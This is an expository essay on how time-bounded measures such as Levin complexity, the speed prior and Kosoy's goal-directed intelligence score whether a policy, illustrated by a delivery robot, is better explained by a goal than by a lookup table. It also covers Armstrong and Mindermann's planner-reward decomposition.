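A single short program can nevertheless find both strings. It uses the procedure that makes Kt computable to list every string whose Kt is at most n/2, then takes the first n-bit string missing from the list as x. It repeats this with x as input to find y. Each round takes at most about n² × 2^(n/2) steps, so the running time of the two rounds together adds n/2 + 2 log n + 1 bits. The program contains only the number n and a fixed amount of code. The pair's Kt is therefore at most n/2 plus a multiple of log n, about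 half of what the chain rule would require.

With n = 1,000, the separate complexities add up to more than 1,000 bits, while the program that finds both strings needs about 521 bits for time and a few more for its length. If we extend this in the same way to ten strings, their separate complexities add up to more than 5,000 bits, but finding all ten together adds only about 523 bits for time.

The discrepancy arises because Kt takes the logarithm of the total running time only once. When one program runs after another, their lengths and running times both add up. Two runs of 2^500 steps take 2^501 steps in total, which adds 501 bits. Adding their separate logarithms would give 1,000 bits, as if the running times had been multiplied.

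#### What this does to the robot's accounts

Separating the goal from the behavior adds little to the total here, because printing the goal takes almost no time. The goal, map and planner are 500 bits long, and printing them on their own brings their Levin complexity to about 509 bits. Given these, computing the routes for 1,000 jobs adds about 40 bits for time. The sum is 549 bits, only 9 more than the 540 for the combined program.

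The error becomes large when one also scores each job separately. Once the goal is known, searching for a single route adds 30 bits, while a program that contains the route totals about 24. If brute force is the only way to plan, knowing the goal therefore doesn't reduce the total for any single route. Adding up 1,000 jobs then gives more than 24,000 bits for the behavior given the goal, although one program can do all the searches for 40. An observer who counted job by job would conclude that the goal explains none of the behavior, but over all 1,000 jobs, the goal-plus-planner description takes over 19,000 fewer bits than the table. This conflict doesn't arise under K, because once the goal is known, the routes add almost nothing, whether counted separately or together.

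The safe procedure is to add the running times before taking the logarithm. If only separate values are available, they can still support a goal-based description, because the easy half of the chain rule holds for Kt, meaning that running one program after the other never needs many more bits than the sum of their totals. If the bits for the goal plus the bits for the behavior given the goal are clearly fewer than the total for a direct description, the combined program also has a lower total. If they are more, the comparison is inconclusive, because the sum may overstate the combined program's total.

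For a pair of items, the sum of the two terms can be too high by a factor of about two. A program that prints both items can easily be changed to print only one, so neither term can be much larger than the complexity of the pair. Lee and Romashchenko use this argument for measures with a polynomial time limit, and it also works for Kt. Ronneburger's strings come close to this factor of two. With 1,000 items, the same argument allows a factor of about 1,000.

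#### Fixed time limits and planners that toss coins

It is still unknown whether the chain rule holds for complexity with a fixed time limit. According to Kabanets and Kolokolova, Kolmogorov suggested in the late 1960s that disproving it might be a way to prove that P and NP differ. Luc Longpré and Osamu Watanabe showed in 1995 that the rule for pairs holds if P equals NP, so a disproof would be enough. Ronneburger's result does not settle the question because its construction needs exponentially many steps, which Kt allows in return for more bits but a polynomial time limit rules out.

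Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026) proved in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* that the chain rule also fails for rKt, the version of Kt in which programs may use random bits. Ronneburger's construction requires a search that finds the same string every time, and nobody knows how to guarantee this for the corresponding randomized search. Hu and colleagues instead showed that if the chain rule held with a small error, a fairly fast algorithm could estimate rKt, which would contradict a lower bound that Oliveira proved in 2019. The discrepancy they establish is smaller than Ronneburger's but exceeds every fixed power of log n for infinitely many n. They leave open whether it ever reaches a fixed fraction of n, though they prove a discrepancy that large for programs that also receive another string as input, which may be much longer than the two being described. A map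 supplied to both the planner and the table would be such an input.

One step of their proof concerns the value of long searches. If the chain rule held for rKt with a small error, every string would have a nearly optimal program whose running time added only a few bits. If both halves of a string took long to compute, their complexities would add up to much more than the complexity of the whole, which would violate the chain rule. At least one half must therefore have a fast program. Cutting the slow half again and repeating this about log n times gives a fast program for the entire string, with a total complexity only slightly above the minimum.

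If that were true, a long search could never save many bits compared with the best fast program. The robot's 1,000 routes would be a counterexample if brute force were the only way to plan them and the table were the only fast program. Each half of the list would then take 500 searches, and avoiding the searches would mean writing out 10,000 bits.

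## The speed prior and other prices for time

In Levin complexity, doubling a program's running time adds as much as making the program one bit longer. Other measures weight the logarithm of the running time differently or don't use a logarithm. The best known is the speed prior, a probability distribution over data that Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in a 2000 report and presented in a separate 2002 paper. It gives less weight both to data that are slow to compute and to data that need a long program.

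### Running programs in phases

The speed prior is based on FAST, an algorithm that runs all programs in phases. These phases are the rounds of Levin's universal search, but FAST prints the programs' output instead of looking for the solution to a problem. As in Levin's search, a program of length ℓ that takes t steps first finishes in phase ℓ + log t, rounded up.

To get probabilities from this, imagine choosing a phase and a program at random. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses is i, so phase i has probability 2^−i. Further tosses supply the bits of the program, so a particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. The speed prior S(x) is the probability that the program's output in the chosen phase begins with x:

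S(x) = Σ_i 2^−i × Σ_p 2^−ℓ(p),

where the second sum covers the programs that reach x in phase i.

A program that finishes in one phase also finishes in every later one, because its time doubles from phase to phase. If i₀ is the first phase in which it finishes, the probabilities of that phase and all later ones add up to 2 × 2^−i₀. Multiplying by 2^−ℓ and replacing i₀ with ℓ + log t gives the program a weight of about

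2^−ℓ × 2^−(ℓ + log t) = 2^−2ℓ / t.

Because i₀ is rounded up, the exact weight lies between one and two times this value. For example, a 10-bit program that takes 2^20 steps first finishes in phase 30. Its weight is 2 × 2^−30 × 2^−10 = 2^−39, and the formula gives 2^−40. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves the same formula up to a constant factor.

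Length counts twice because a longer program gets less time in each phase and is also less likely to come up in the coin tosses. The negative logarithm of the weight is 2ℓ + log t, so doubling the running time adds half as much to it as making the program one bit longer.

For m jobs, the delivery robot's goal-plus-planner description is 500 bits long and takes m × 2^30 steps, so twice its length plus the log of its number of steps is 1,030 + log m. The table is 20m bits long and takes about 20m steps, which gives 40m + log 20 + log m. The goal-plus-planner description therefore has more weight when m is above 25.6. This puts the break-even point at 26 jobs, the same as under K, compared with 27 under Kt. At 26 jobs, the speed prior gives the goal-plus-planner description about 20,000 times the weight of the table. Weights of 2^−ℓ/t, which correspond to Kt, would give the table about 50 times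 the weight of the goal-plus-planner description.

### An assumption about where data come from

The weights rest on the assumption in Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) that a machine with limited computing resources generates the data deterministically. Schmidhuber postulates that the total probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. Doubling t therefore halves the upper bound on this probability.

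This is a stronger assumption than the one behind the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. That prior gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ, however long it runs. Solomonoff's theory requires only that some program can compute the probabilities of the data, so the data may contain real randomness.

Schmidhuber had already applied the speed prior to the whole universe in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). If the universe is a sample from this distribution, the chance that its history continues beyond the current phase of FAST is at most 50 percent, and an infinite future has probability zero. One can use the prior without believing that the universe was sampled from it, since Schmidhuber argues that its predictions stay close to the best possible even if the actual process is slower than necessary or runs on a different computer.

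On this assumption, the running time covers the whole process that led to the data, wherever it took place. If the depot's computer searched for the robot's routes overnight, that search counts just as much as one on board. A program that just stores the table represents a history in which every bit of the table came from chance. At 1,000 jobs, such a program has a weight of about 2^−40,014, compared with 2^−1,040 for the goal-plus-planner program. The prior therefore strongly favors a history that includes a search, but it gives no reason to think the robot did the searching.

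### What the prior makes computable

To predict how a record x continues, one compares S(xy)/S(x) for different continuations y. This is unreliable with the Solomonoff prior because, as with K, some programs are always still running, and no algorithm can tell how much weight they will add. Under the speed prior, the phases after phase k add at most 2^−k in total. If the programs found by the end of phase 30 contribute 2^−20, the error is at most about 0.1 percent.

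Schmidhuber also proved that if some program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps, then the influence of programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. This can take a very long time. Suppose a set of rules prints n turns in n steps. A planner has a description 40 bits shorter but needs n² steps, because it rereads the whole history before each turn. Since length counts twice, the planner starts with 2^80 times the weight of the rules. The rules overtake it only after 2^80 turns, which is far more than anyone could record.

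### The prior based on Kt

Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x),

where the sum covers all programs that output x, and t(p, x) is the time that p takes. The negative logarithm of each term is ℓ + log t, the quantity that Kt minimizes. They proved that this prior satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate and that slow programs drop out of it too.

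Such a prior limits the number of wrong predictions. Suppose a predictor receives the robot's jobs and always names the more probable next turn. It is wrong only if the actual turn had a probability of at most 1/2, so each error at least halves the probability of the record. After 1,000 jobs, or 20,000 turns, the goal-plus-planner program alone gives the record a probability of about 2^−540 under the Kt-based prior, so the predictor can have made at most about 540 errors. Under the speed prior, the limit is about 1,040. Doubling the number of jobs raises either limit by only one. The predictor does not need to be told the goal, because the sum over all programs includes the one that contains it.

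Filan and colleagues proved that, under both priors, the number of errors grows at most in proportion to log n for any sequence a program can compute in polynomial time. For random sequences, they proved a bound only for the Kt-based prior. It applies when an algorithm can estimate the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time. The expected number of errors then exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities by at most a constant times √(n log n).

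The proof fails for the speed prior because length counts twice. A record of n fair coin tosses has a probability of 2^−n, but the speed prior gives it about 2^−2n, and the resulting bound on errors grows as fast as n. The researchers suspect that no comparable guarantee exists for the speed prior, but they left the question open. The same doubling applies to a robot's occasional mistakes, so if listing three wrong turns takes 43 bits, they count as 86 under the speed prior.

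#### Computing the two priors

The Kt-based prior predicts more kinds of data, but it is harder to compute. Filan and colleagues showed how to approximate the speed prior for a record of n bits in exponential time, while their method for the Kt-based prior takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2^n. If a program can compute the record in polynomial time, the speed prior takes polynomial time to approximate and the Kt-based prior takes exponential time.

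The difference comes from long programs that finish quickly. There could be 2^(k+1) programs of length k + 1, each finishing in about k + 1 steps. In the Kt-based prior, their weights would total 1/(k + 1), so after k phases the missing weight may be that large instead of 2^−k. For the robot's 1,000 jobs, the speed prior would take about 1,040 phases and the Kt-based prior about 2^540. Even 1,040 phases take more than 2^1,040 steps, so the polynomial bound has an enormous constant. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) restricts the speed prior to programs of a fixed length, which leaves a finite number of programs to run.

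No algorithm that approximates either prior to within a fixed small error can run in polynomial time on every record. If one did, we could use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the approximation assigns the lower probability. This sequence could be computed in polynomial time, so a predictor using the approximation should make few errors on it, but it would be wrong at every step.

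### Limits, proportional charges and memory

Time-limited complexity sets a hard limit on computation steps instead of adding a penalty for them. If the limit is 2^20 steps per job, the robot's crude planner is excluded, and the table remains the better description for any number of jobs. A planner that takes 2^15 steps per job is allowed without penalty, so if its code is no longer than the crude planner's, the goal-plus-planner description is favored from the 26th job on. The result also depends on whether the limit applies to each job or to all of them together. With a total limit of 2^40 steps, the crude planner could handle at most 1,024 jobs.

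Filan and colleagues compare their Kt-based prior with Vladimir Vovk's 1989 method, which sets limits on length and time in advance. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, unlike theirs, but it can fail on data that take slightly longer to compute than the limit allows. Their prior covers every polynomial running time without requiring a choice of limit.

Another possibility is to add a penalty proportional to time. At one bit per million steps, the crude planner's 2^30 steps add about 1,074 bits per job. The table grows by only 20 bits per job, so its total is always lower. The planner that takes 2^15 steps adds about 0.03 bits per job and has a lower total than the table from the 26th job on. In general, searching for a route can give a lower total only if it adds fewer than the 20 bits needed to write the route down, which at this rate means taking fewer than 20 million steps. At one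 bit per billion steps, even the crude planner adds only about 1.07 bits per job, and it has a lower total than the table from the 27th job on.

A proportional charge gives a program a weight of 2^−ℓ × 2^(−t/1,000,000). The second factor is the probability that a computer is still working after t steps if it has a 50 percent chance of breaking down in every million steps. Proportional charges add up to the same total whether jobs are scored separately or together, which avoids a difficulty with Levin complexity, where scoring them separately can give a far higher total. But proportional charges depend much more on the reference machine. On a machine that needs 30 times as many steps, the charge of 1,074 bits becomes about 32,000, while Kt rises by only 5 bits.

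A complexity measure can limit memory as well as time. *Improving the Space-Bounded Version of Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem via "Naive" Derandomization* (2010) defines one as the length of the shortest program that works within t steps and s cells of memory. The choice of machine affects memory limits less than time limits. According to *Inequalities for space-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* (2020), moving a computation to a machine with fewer memory tapes takes only on the order of log s extra cells.

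The robot's crude planner needs little memory because it stores only the route it is trying and the best one so far. Suppose this takes 100 cells, while the faster planner keeps partial results in 2^14 cells and reading the table takes 10. A limit of 1,000 cells then excludes the faster planner, and adding a limit of 2^20 steps excludes the crude one as well. If the logarithm of the number of cells is added to Kt instead, the faster planner's total rises by 14 bits, which nearly cancels the 15 bits it saves on time. Both planners are then favored from the 27th job on. These figures leave out the memory that holds the program itself. Adding one bit for each of those cells would count length twice, as the speed prior does.

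The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of goal-directedness that counts five resources, but time and memory are enough to show how much the form of the penalty for using them matters. The table below assumes that both planners have code of equal length.

| Charge | Crude planner (2^30 steps per job) is favored | Faster planner (2^15 steps per job) is favored |
|---|---|---|
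| None (K) | From 26 jobs | From 26 jobs |
| Logarithm of time (Kt) | From 27 jobs | From 26 jobs |
| Speed prior | From 26 jobs | From 26 jobs |
| Logarithms of time and memory | From 27 jobs | From 27 jobs |
| Limit of 2^20 steps per job | Never | From 26 jobs |
| One bit per million steps | Never | From 26 jobs |

For this robot, the result depends more on the form of the time penalty than on whether there is one. A logarithmic penalty moves the crossover by at most one job, while a hard limit or a proportional penalty can remove it. The hard limit and the proportional penalty each need a number from outside the theory, such as how long the clerk at the depot can wait for a prediction or what a million steps cost in electricity, and changing that number can reverse the result. A logarithmic penalty has no built-in time scale, because measuring time in different units adds the same constant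 to every total.

### Levin complexity in an intelligence test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) penalize computation time because the definition of intelligence they started from can't be used directly as a test. That definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent by its expected rewards in all computable environments, weighting each environment by 2^−K. K is not computable, and an environment with a short program may take so long to respond that the test never ends.

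Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced K with a version of Levin complexity that adds the logarithm of the environment's slowest single response time to the length of its program. Total time would not work because the interaction can continue forever, and average time may not converge. The slowest response time can also grow without limit, as in an environment that checks at step i whether i is prime, so the definition covers only the first n interactions. The test then draws environments with probabilities based on 2 to the power of minus this complexity. The researchers also considered a fixed time limit but noted that it would require an arbitrary constant.

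Whether we count the slowest response or the average can also matter for a policy. Suppose the robot's planner takes 2^40 steps for one difficult job and 2^30 for each of 999 others. Counting the slowest response adds 40 bits to the program's length, while counting the average adds about 31.

An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-test, used Kt to grade letter series by difficulty. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and the series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, which continues with d, has a complexity of 14. A difference of 5 bits means that universal search takes about 32 times as many steps. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their results on a standard IQ test. But later work showed that specialized programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measured at most a part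 of intelligence.

### Levin complexity relative to a language model

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, uses a language model as the reference machine. The model first generates some reasoning, which Pass calls thinking, and then an output. For a prompt y, an output z and a particular piece of thinking H, the complexity is

min over t of { −log P(z | y, first t tokens of H) + log κ(t) },

where tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes, P is the model's probability for the output, and κ(t) is the cost of using t tokens of thinking. The first term takes the place of program length. Pass proved that it differs by less than 2 bits from the number of random bits one would have to fix to force the model to produce z. Since thinking varies from run to run, the final measure is the median over many runs, so one lucky train of thought has little effect.

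The value of a prompt is how much it lowers this complexity. If a prompt is worth b bits, reproducing the output without it typically takes 2^b times as much computation. Pass applies the measure to hints and partial solutions, but one could also use it for goals. Suppose a model already has the map and the delivery address. Without a goal, it gives each of the robot's 2^20 routes the same probability, so the right one has a complexity of 20 bits. Given the words "take the shortest route", it typically generates 256 tokens of thinking and then gives the right route a probability of 1/4. If we ignore the computation needed to read the prompt and write the answer, the complexity is now 2 + 8 = 10 bits. The goal is worth 10 bits, so reproducing the route with it takes about a thousandth of the computation. The crude planner's search would add 30 bits for the same route.

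A goal stated in a few words may therefore take little computation to decode. According to Pass, a single token can raise the probability of a long output by hundreds of bits, much as a short key can decrypt a long message.

Pass tried the measure on twelve grade-school mathematics problems with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model ran 64 times on each problem with the first step of a correct solution as a prompt, and 64 times without it. In six problems, the step had a positive value at all three quantiles Pass highlighted (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). In five of these six, the step made the correct answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, but when the model could think first, it needed less thinking with the step than without it to make the correct answer likely. In the other six problems, the effect was harmful, negligible or mixed.

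The results also depended on whether the thinking already existed. Pass's default setting weights generating a token 32 times as heavily as reading one. In several problems, the first step was valuable if the model had to generate its thinking but had almost no value if the model could reread existing thinking. In others, the step kept substantial value even then, which suggests that it also steered the model toward the correct answer.

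The measure doesn't count the training that makes a goal easy to decode. At 16 bits per parameter, the small model takes up about 24 billion bits, and a program for an ordinary universal computer would have to include those bits or a shorter way to produce them. The 10 bits in the robot example therefore apply only to an observer who already has a suitable model. The same goal could be far harder to decode for an observer with a different model.

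## Defining goal-directedness by the cost gap between policy and goal

The comparisons so far all began with a given goal, such as delivering parcels by the shortest route. An observer who knows only the policy must also find the goal, and a contrived goal that rewards doing whatever the policy does always fits.

A goal that ranks whole histories can fit behavior that no ranking of individual states explains. In the comments on *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an essay on this problem, a reader objected that some behavior fits no goal, such as that of a system that moves from state A to B, then to C, then back to A. The system seems to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, which no ranking of the three states allows. However, its behavior perfectly fits a goal that favors histories in which B follows A, C follows B and A follows C.

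An environment model can be contrived too. If any departure from the policy leads to disaster in the model, the policy is optimal for the simple goal of avoiding disaster. So forbidding goals that refer to the system's own actions would not be enough. Most proposals instead count the bits in both the goal and the model, because a contrived goal or model has to contain the whole policy.

### Measuring the gap by length alone

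Michele Campolo has suggested that a low Kolmogorov complexity distinguishes goal-directed policies. Campolo compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly, one by searching through the possible games and the other by following a stored list of moves. If someone changed the winning condition, only the searching program would still win. Campolo adds that a list usually grows with the environment, as the delivery robot's table does, while a goal need not. For example, a learning procedure can produce a policy for leaving a maze from a simple reward, which is 1 at the exit and slightly negative everywhere else. The same short description also works for a larger maze. A reward that gave every square its own patternless value would be about as long as a list.

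A policy can be short without having a goal in any interesting sense. A program that always takes the same action is very short, but it does nothing to ensure it can keep taking that action. Campolo considered excluding such cases by requiring goals to concern the world and not just the system's own output. Length is also a poor measure of how strongly a system pursues its goal. A quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 10 percent of options, is about as short as a program that always picks the best one.

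*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* looks for complex behavior with a simple goal. It defines an agent's telos as

K(policy) + c − (K(goal) + specification cost).

The constant c covers the code that turns a policy into a contrived goal, so the first two terms are the cost of explaining the policy by its contrived goal. The specification cost is the number of bits needed to pick out the policy from those that are optimal for the goal. Without the specification cost, a reward of 0 for everything would be an excellent explanation, since it is very short and every policy is optimal for it. Picking out one policy from all of them takes nearly K(policy) bits, which cancels the advantage of the short reward.

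By this measure, a pocket calculator has almost no telos, because a goal of giving the right answers is as complex as the calculator's behavior. In the essay, a hypothetical AI that maximizes the number of paperclips has an enormous telos, because a short program can recognize paperclips while the AI responds differently to every obstacle. Humans fall somewhere in between, because no simple goal summarizes their many separate adaptations.

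In the paperclip example, "the optimal policy for this goal" is itself a short description of the policy. If the AI runs a planner, then K(policy) is at most the combined length of the goal, the planner and its information about the world. This limit holds however varied the AI's responses are. If the planner and its information take 10,000 bits, the telos is at most about 10,000 + c.

Campolo's proposal relies on the same fact, since a simple goal and a learning procedure make the policy short to describe. Under K, a policy that is short to describe because of its goal cannot be far more complex than that goal unless the planner is long. The paperclip AI's behavior seems complex because it takes so much computation to produce, which K does not measure.

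The telos margin partly avoids this problem because it defines optimality using Solomonoff's method of prediction, which no program can carry out exactly. The ideal policy for a goal may therefore have no program. But real systems run programs, and the definition requires their behavior to be exactly optimal. If the delivery robot takes a single wrong turn, the shortest-route goal no longer fits, and any goal that does fit must include an exception for the mistake.

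### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence counts computation and does not require exact optimality. It treats a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states, which receives one symbol at a time. A circuit computes the machine's next state and its output, and a program P prints the circuit. The definition counts five resources:

| Resource | Quantity |
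|---|---|
| Description | Length of P in bits |
| Computation time | Size of the circuit |
| Computation space | Depth of the circuit or logarithm of the number of internal states, whichever is larger |
| Precomputation time | Number of steps P takes to print the circuit |
| Precomputation space | Memory that P needs |

The combined cost C is a weighted sum of these quantities, with the two times replaced by their logarithms so that trying all strings of n bits counts about as much as storing n bits. Description has a weight of 1, and someone has to choose the other four weights, any of which may be zero. In a trained system, precomputation corresponds to training.

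Rewards and environments also have a cost C, because similar machines can compute them. Let U be a utility function and let ζ be a prior, meaning the system's beliefs about its environment before it has observed anything. The reference prior ζ₀ weights every environment in proportion to 2^−C. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a U and a ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, in expected utility under ζ, satisfies

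C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g.

The cost of the prior, D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ), is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far ζ is from ζ₀. The inequality requires every policy that achieves the goal as well as π to cost at least as much as the goal, the prior and g bits together. This includes π itself, so g cannot exceed C(π) − C(U) − D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ). The policy π may make mistakes, but they make it easier for a low-cost policy to do as well.

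The order of the priors matters. Kosoy writes the term as D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ), which is infinite if ζ rules out anything that ζ₀ allows, so it excludes dogmatic beliefs. But the term is only 10 bits for a prior that leaves 1/1,024 of its weight on ζ₀ and puts the rest on a single contrived environment. If that environment penalizes every departure from a patternless table, a system that follows the table for no purpose can score high. Reversing the order to D(ζ ‖ ζ₀) prevents this, because the term is then about equal to the environment's own C when the prior concentrates on one environment. The example below uses the reversed order.

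#### The delivery robot's score

Suppose that the delivery robot has 1,000 jobs, that length and both kinds of time have a price of 1, and that space is free. Of the 500 bits in its goal-plus-planner description, let 400 be for the goal and the map and 100 for the planner. If the time needed to evaluate the goal and simulate the map adds 40 bits, then the goal and the prior cost 440 bits together. Three programs could produce the policy:

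| What the program does | Length | Precomputation time | Computation time | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints a circuit with the stored table | 20,000 | 15 | 15 | 20,030 |
| Prints a circuit that searches for each route | 500 | 30 | 30 | 560 |
| Searches for all the routes, then prints a circuit with the finished table | 500 | 40 | 15 | 555 |

An onboard search counts twice because a circuit cannot repeat a step by looping. A search of 2^30 steps needs about 2^30 gates, and printing them takes at least as many steps. If no policy with a lower combined total for length and computation performs as well, the robot's goal-directed intelligence with respect to this goal is 555 − 440 = 115 bits.

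The planner's code accounts for 100 of these bits, which is also the gap under K. If each route took 300 bits and brute force remained the only way to find one, searching in advance would take about 839 bits in total. The score would then rise to about 400, while the gap under K would stay at 100.

The contrived goal for this robot has to contain a program for its policy, which takes at least 555 bits, so its g is about zero. Writing the contrived goal more cleverly cannot raise g much, because anyone with a program for that goal can turn it into a program for the policy by testing each possible turn and choosing the one that earns the reward. Testing two turns takes two evaluations, which add about one bit for time, and a little code, so C(π) can exceed C(U) by only a few bits.

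A robot that follows 1,000 patternless routes has a policy that takes far more bits, about 20,030, but it also scores close to zero. Its contrived goal takes just as many bits, and a policy that takes few bits could serve any simple goal as well as these routes do. A robot that always turns left scores close to zero too, because g cannot exceed the few bits that its policy takes.

### The version without time

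Kosoy first thought that the definition had to count computation. With K in place of C, the phrase "optimal policy for U and ζ" describes the policy in K(U) + K(ζ) bits plus a constant for the planner, so the gap could never exceed that constant. Kosoy later withdrew this argument because it holds only if a program can compute ζ. In the version without time, the Solomonoff prior replaces ζ₀ and so adds no bits when used as the prior, but no program can compute it. A policy that is optimal for a simple U under this prior may have no program at all, in which case the gap has no limit.

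Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gave a revised version:

g(π) = sup over U and M of { min K(π′) − K(U, M) },

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π. M is a universal machine that determines the Solomonoff prior, so a strange prior has to pay for a strange machine. Any computable policy scores at most about K(π), and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reads the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant. The score is infinite for AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which maximizes expected utility under the Solomonoff prior and which no program can implement.

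Leaving out computation time can give a low score to a capable agent that could actually run. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considered a program that approximates AIXI, with a number n that sets how long it computes. A short formula can specify an unimaginably large n, such as the Ackermann function at k. The whole program then takes about K(U) + log k + b bits, where b is the length of the general-purpose approximation method. The reader argued, relying on one plausible assumption, that this agent scores at most about 2b + log k. With k = 1,000, the limit is about 2b + 10 bits, even though the agent might pursue its goal almost perfectly.

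Kosoy agreed that the point was important and expects the version without time to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure such as C. The Ackermann-sized computation would then add an enormous number of bits to the policy's total under that measure, and the agent could score high unless a policy with a lower total performed equally well. A consistent definition therefore doesn't need to count computation, but without it a short planner cannot earn a high score by computing for longer.

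#### Open questions about the score

One of Kosoy's conjectures is that chance rarely produces intelligence. If a random procedure selects a policy, the average score should be at most proportional to the procedure's cost. Coin tosses easily produce a complex table, but should almost never produce one that serves a simple goal. The 2023 version replaces the proportional bound with K(procedure) plus a constant.

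It is also unclear which scores are possible. Kosoy asks for a sequence of thresholds with a policy whose score falls between each pair of neighbors, which would show that the scale has no unlimited gaps. For a policy that a machine with n internal states can carry out, K(π) and the score grow at most in proportion to n log n. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether any of these policies come close to this limit. Nobody has determined how much computation it takes to evaluate g, even given the policy's program.

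### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Kosoy's definition looks for a goal that a system achieves well. People often fail to achieve their goals, so an observer of human behavior has to work out both what they want and how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity cannot separate the two. They assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, so no further observation can help. If an ordinary planner p and reward R produce this policy, so do four other pairs:

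| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and returns the policy | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the policy's action, 0 for others |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the policy's action, 0 for others |
| Negated | Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans as p does | −R |

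The proof for the first three pairs starts from the simplest pair that produces the policy. Running that pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few simple operations turn the policy into any of the three. For example, it takes very little code to put a policy inside a planner that ignores its input, or to write a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. If these operations add at most c bits in the chosen language, all three pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

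The negated pair is about as simple as the original for a different reason. Its description differs by only two sign changes, one in the reward and one in the planner. These cancel, so the planner still plans for R. A person who wants to be healthy and plans sensibly thus has the same policy as one who wants to be ill and always does the opposite of what would make them ill.

All the pairs predict the same actions, but the difference between them matters to anyone who wants to help the person, because a helper who maximizes −R would do the greatest possible harm by the standard of R. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, without assumptions about the planner, whatever the helper does, the loss under some compatible reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

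#### Whether the right pair is more complex

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant digits from a social security number change how much people will pay. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to treat the effect as a mistake without treating paying more for better-tasting chocolate as one. The indifferent and greedy pairs contain no such information, because they count nothing the person does as a mistake. Judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, between people and within one person over time, which suggests that the policy alone does not settle them.

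This argument is much weaker than the proof. A pair can contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to produce it. The laws of physics and the initial state of a deterministic universe determine its whole history, and also what would have happened if something had been different. They therefore contain more information than a list of actual events, but they may still be the shortest program that prints the list. Similarly, a person's actual goals and planning habits could be the shortest description of their policy. Even then, they would be at most c bits shorter than the indifferent pair, and the negated pair would still be about equally short.

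### Adding the time to run the planner

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann test whether counting time makes a difference. They define

Kt(p, R) = min { ℓ(α) + ℓ(β) + log t },

where α is a program for the planner, β is a program for the reward, and t is the time α takes to compute the policy from β. They also consider a version that adds t itself instead of its logarithm. The negated pair stays level with the original in both versions, since changing a sign twice takes almost no time.

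The indifferent pair has a speed advantage because its planner never uses the reward. The pair takes no longer to run than the best program for the policy, and its total is only slightly above the policy's own Kt. No other pair can do much better, because running any pair also produces the policy.

A time charge seems more likely to exclude the greedy pair. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each possible action to find out which one earns the reward. With the robot's two possible turns, this doubles the running time, which adds just one bit under Kt but could add a great deal under a charge proportional to time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a planner that can read the reward program avoids this, because it can recognize that the program only wraps a policy and then run that policy once.

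For the delivery robot, counting time can favor the wrong pair of planner and reward. With 26 jobs, the goal-plus-planner description is shorter than the table, but the table's Kt total is 5.7 bits lower. The table could serve as an indifferent planner, paired with a reward of zero. If the extra code for this takes fewer than 5.7 bits, the best explanation under Kt is that the robot wants nothing, even though the best explanation under K is that it wants the shortest route.

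With 1,000 jobs, the table is no longer competitive, but the indifferent pair is. The pair's planner can contain the shortest-route goal, the map and the search code while the official reward is zero. The pair takes about 540 bits, the same as the honest description, because neither length nor running time depends on which part of a program is labeled "reward".

#### Why Kosoy's definition avoids the tie

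Kosoy's definition gives all four alternative pairs a score of about zero or less. If the reward is zero for everything, every policy does equally well, including the simplest in length and computation. The goals in the greedy and anti-greedy pairs are contrived, so they are as complex as the policy. The delivery robot does as badly as possible on the negated goal, so a robot that stands still does at least as well.

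The definition breaks the tie by requiring the system to be good at achieving the goal, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. Counting computation does not break the tie, since the version of the definition without time gives the same results. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this requirement of competence is a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as rational that observations cannot supply. They conclude that people must share some such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. Assuming competence seems reasonable for a delivery robot but is riskier for a person with systematic biases, because a goal that treats the biases as intended may fit the behavior better than the person's actual goal.

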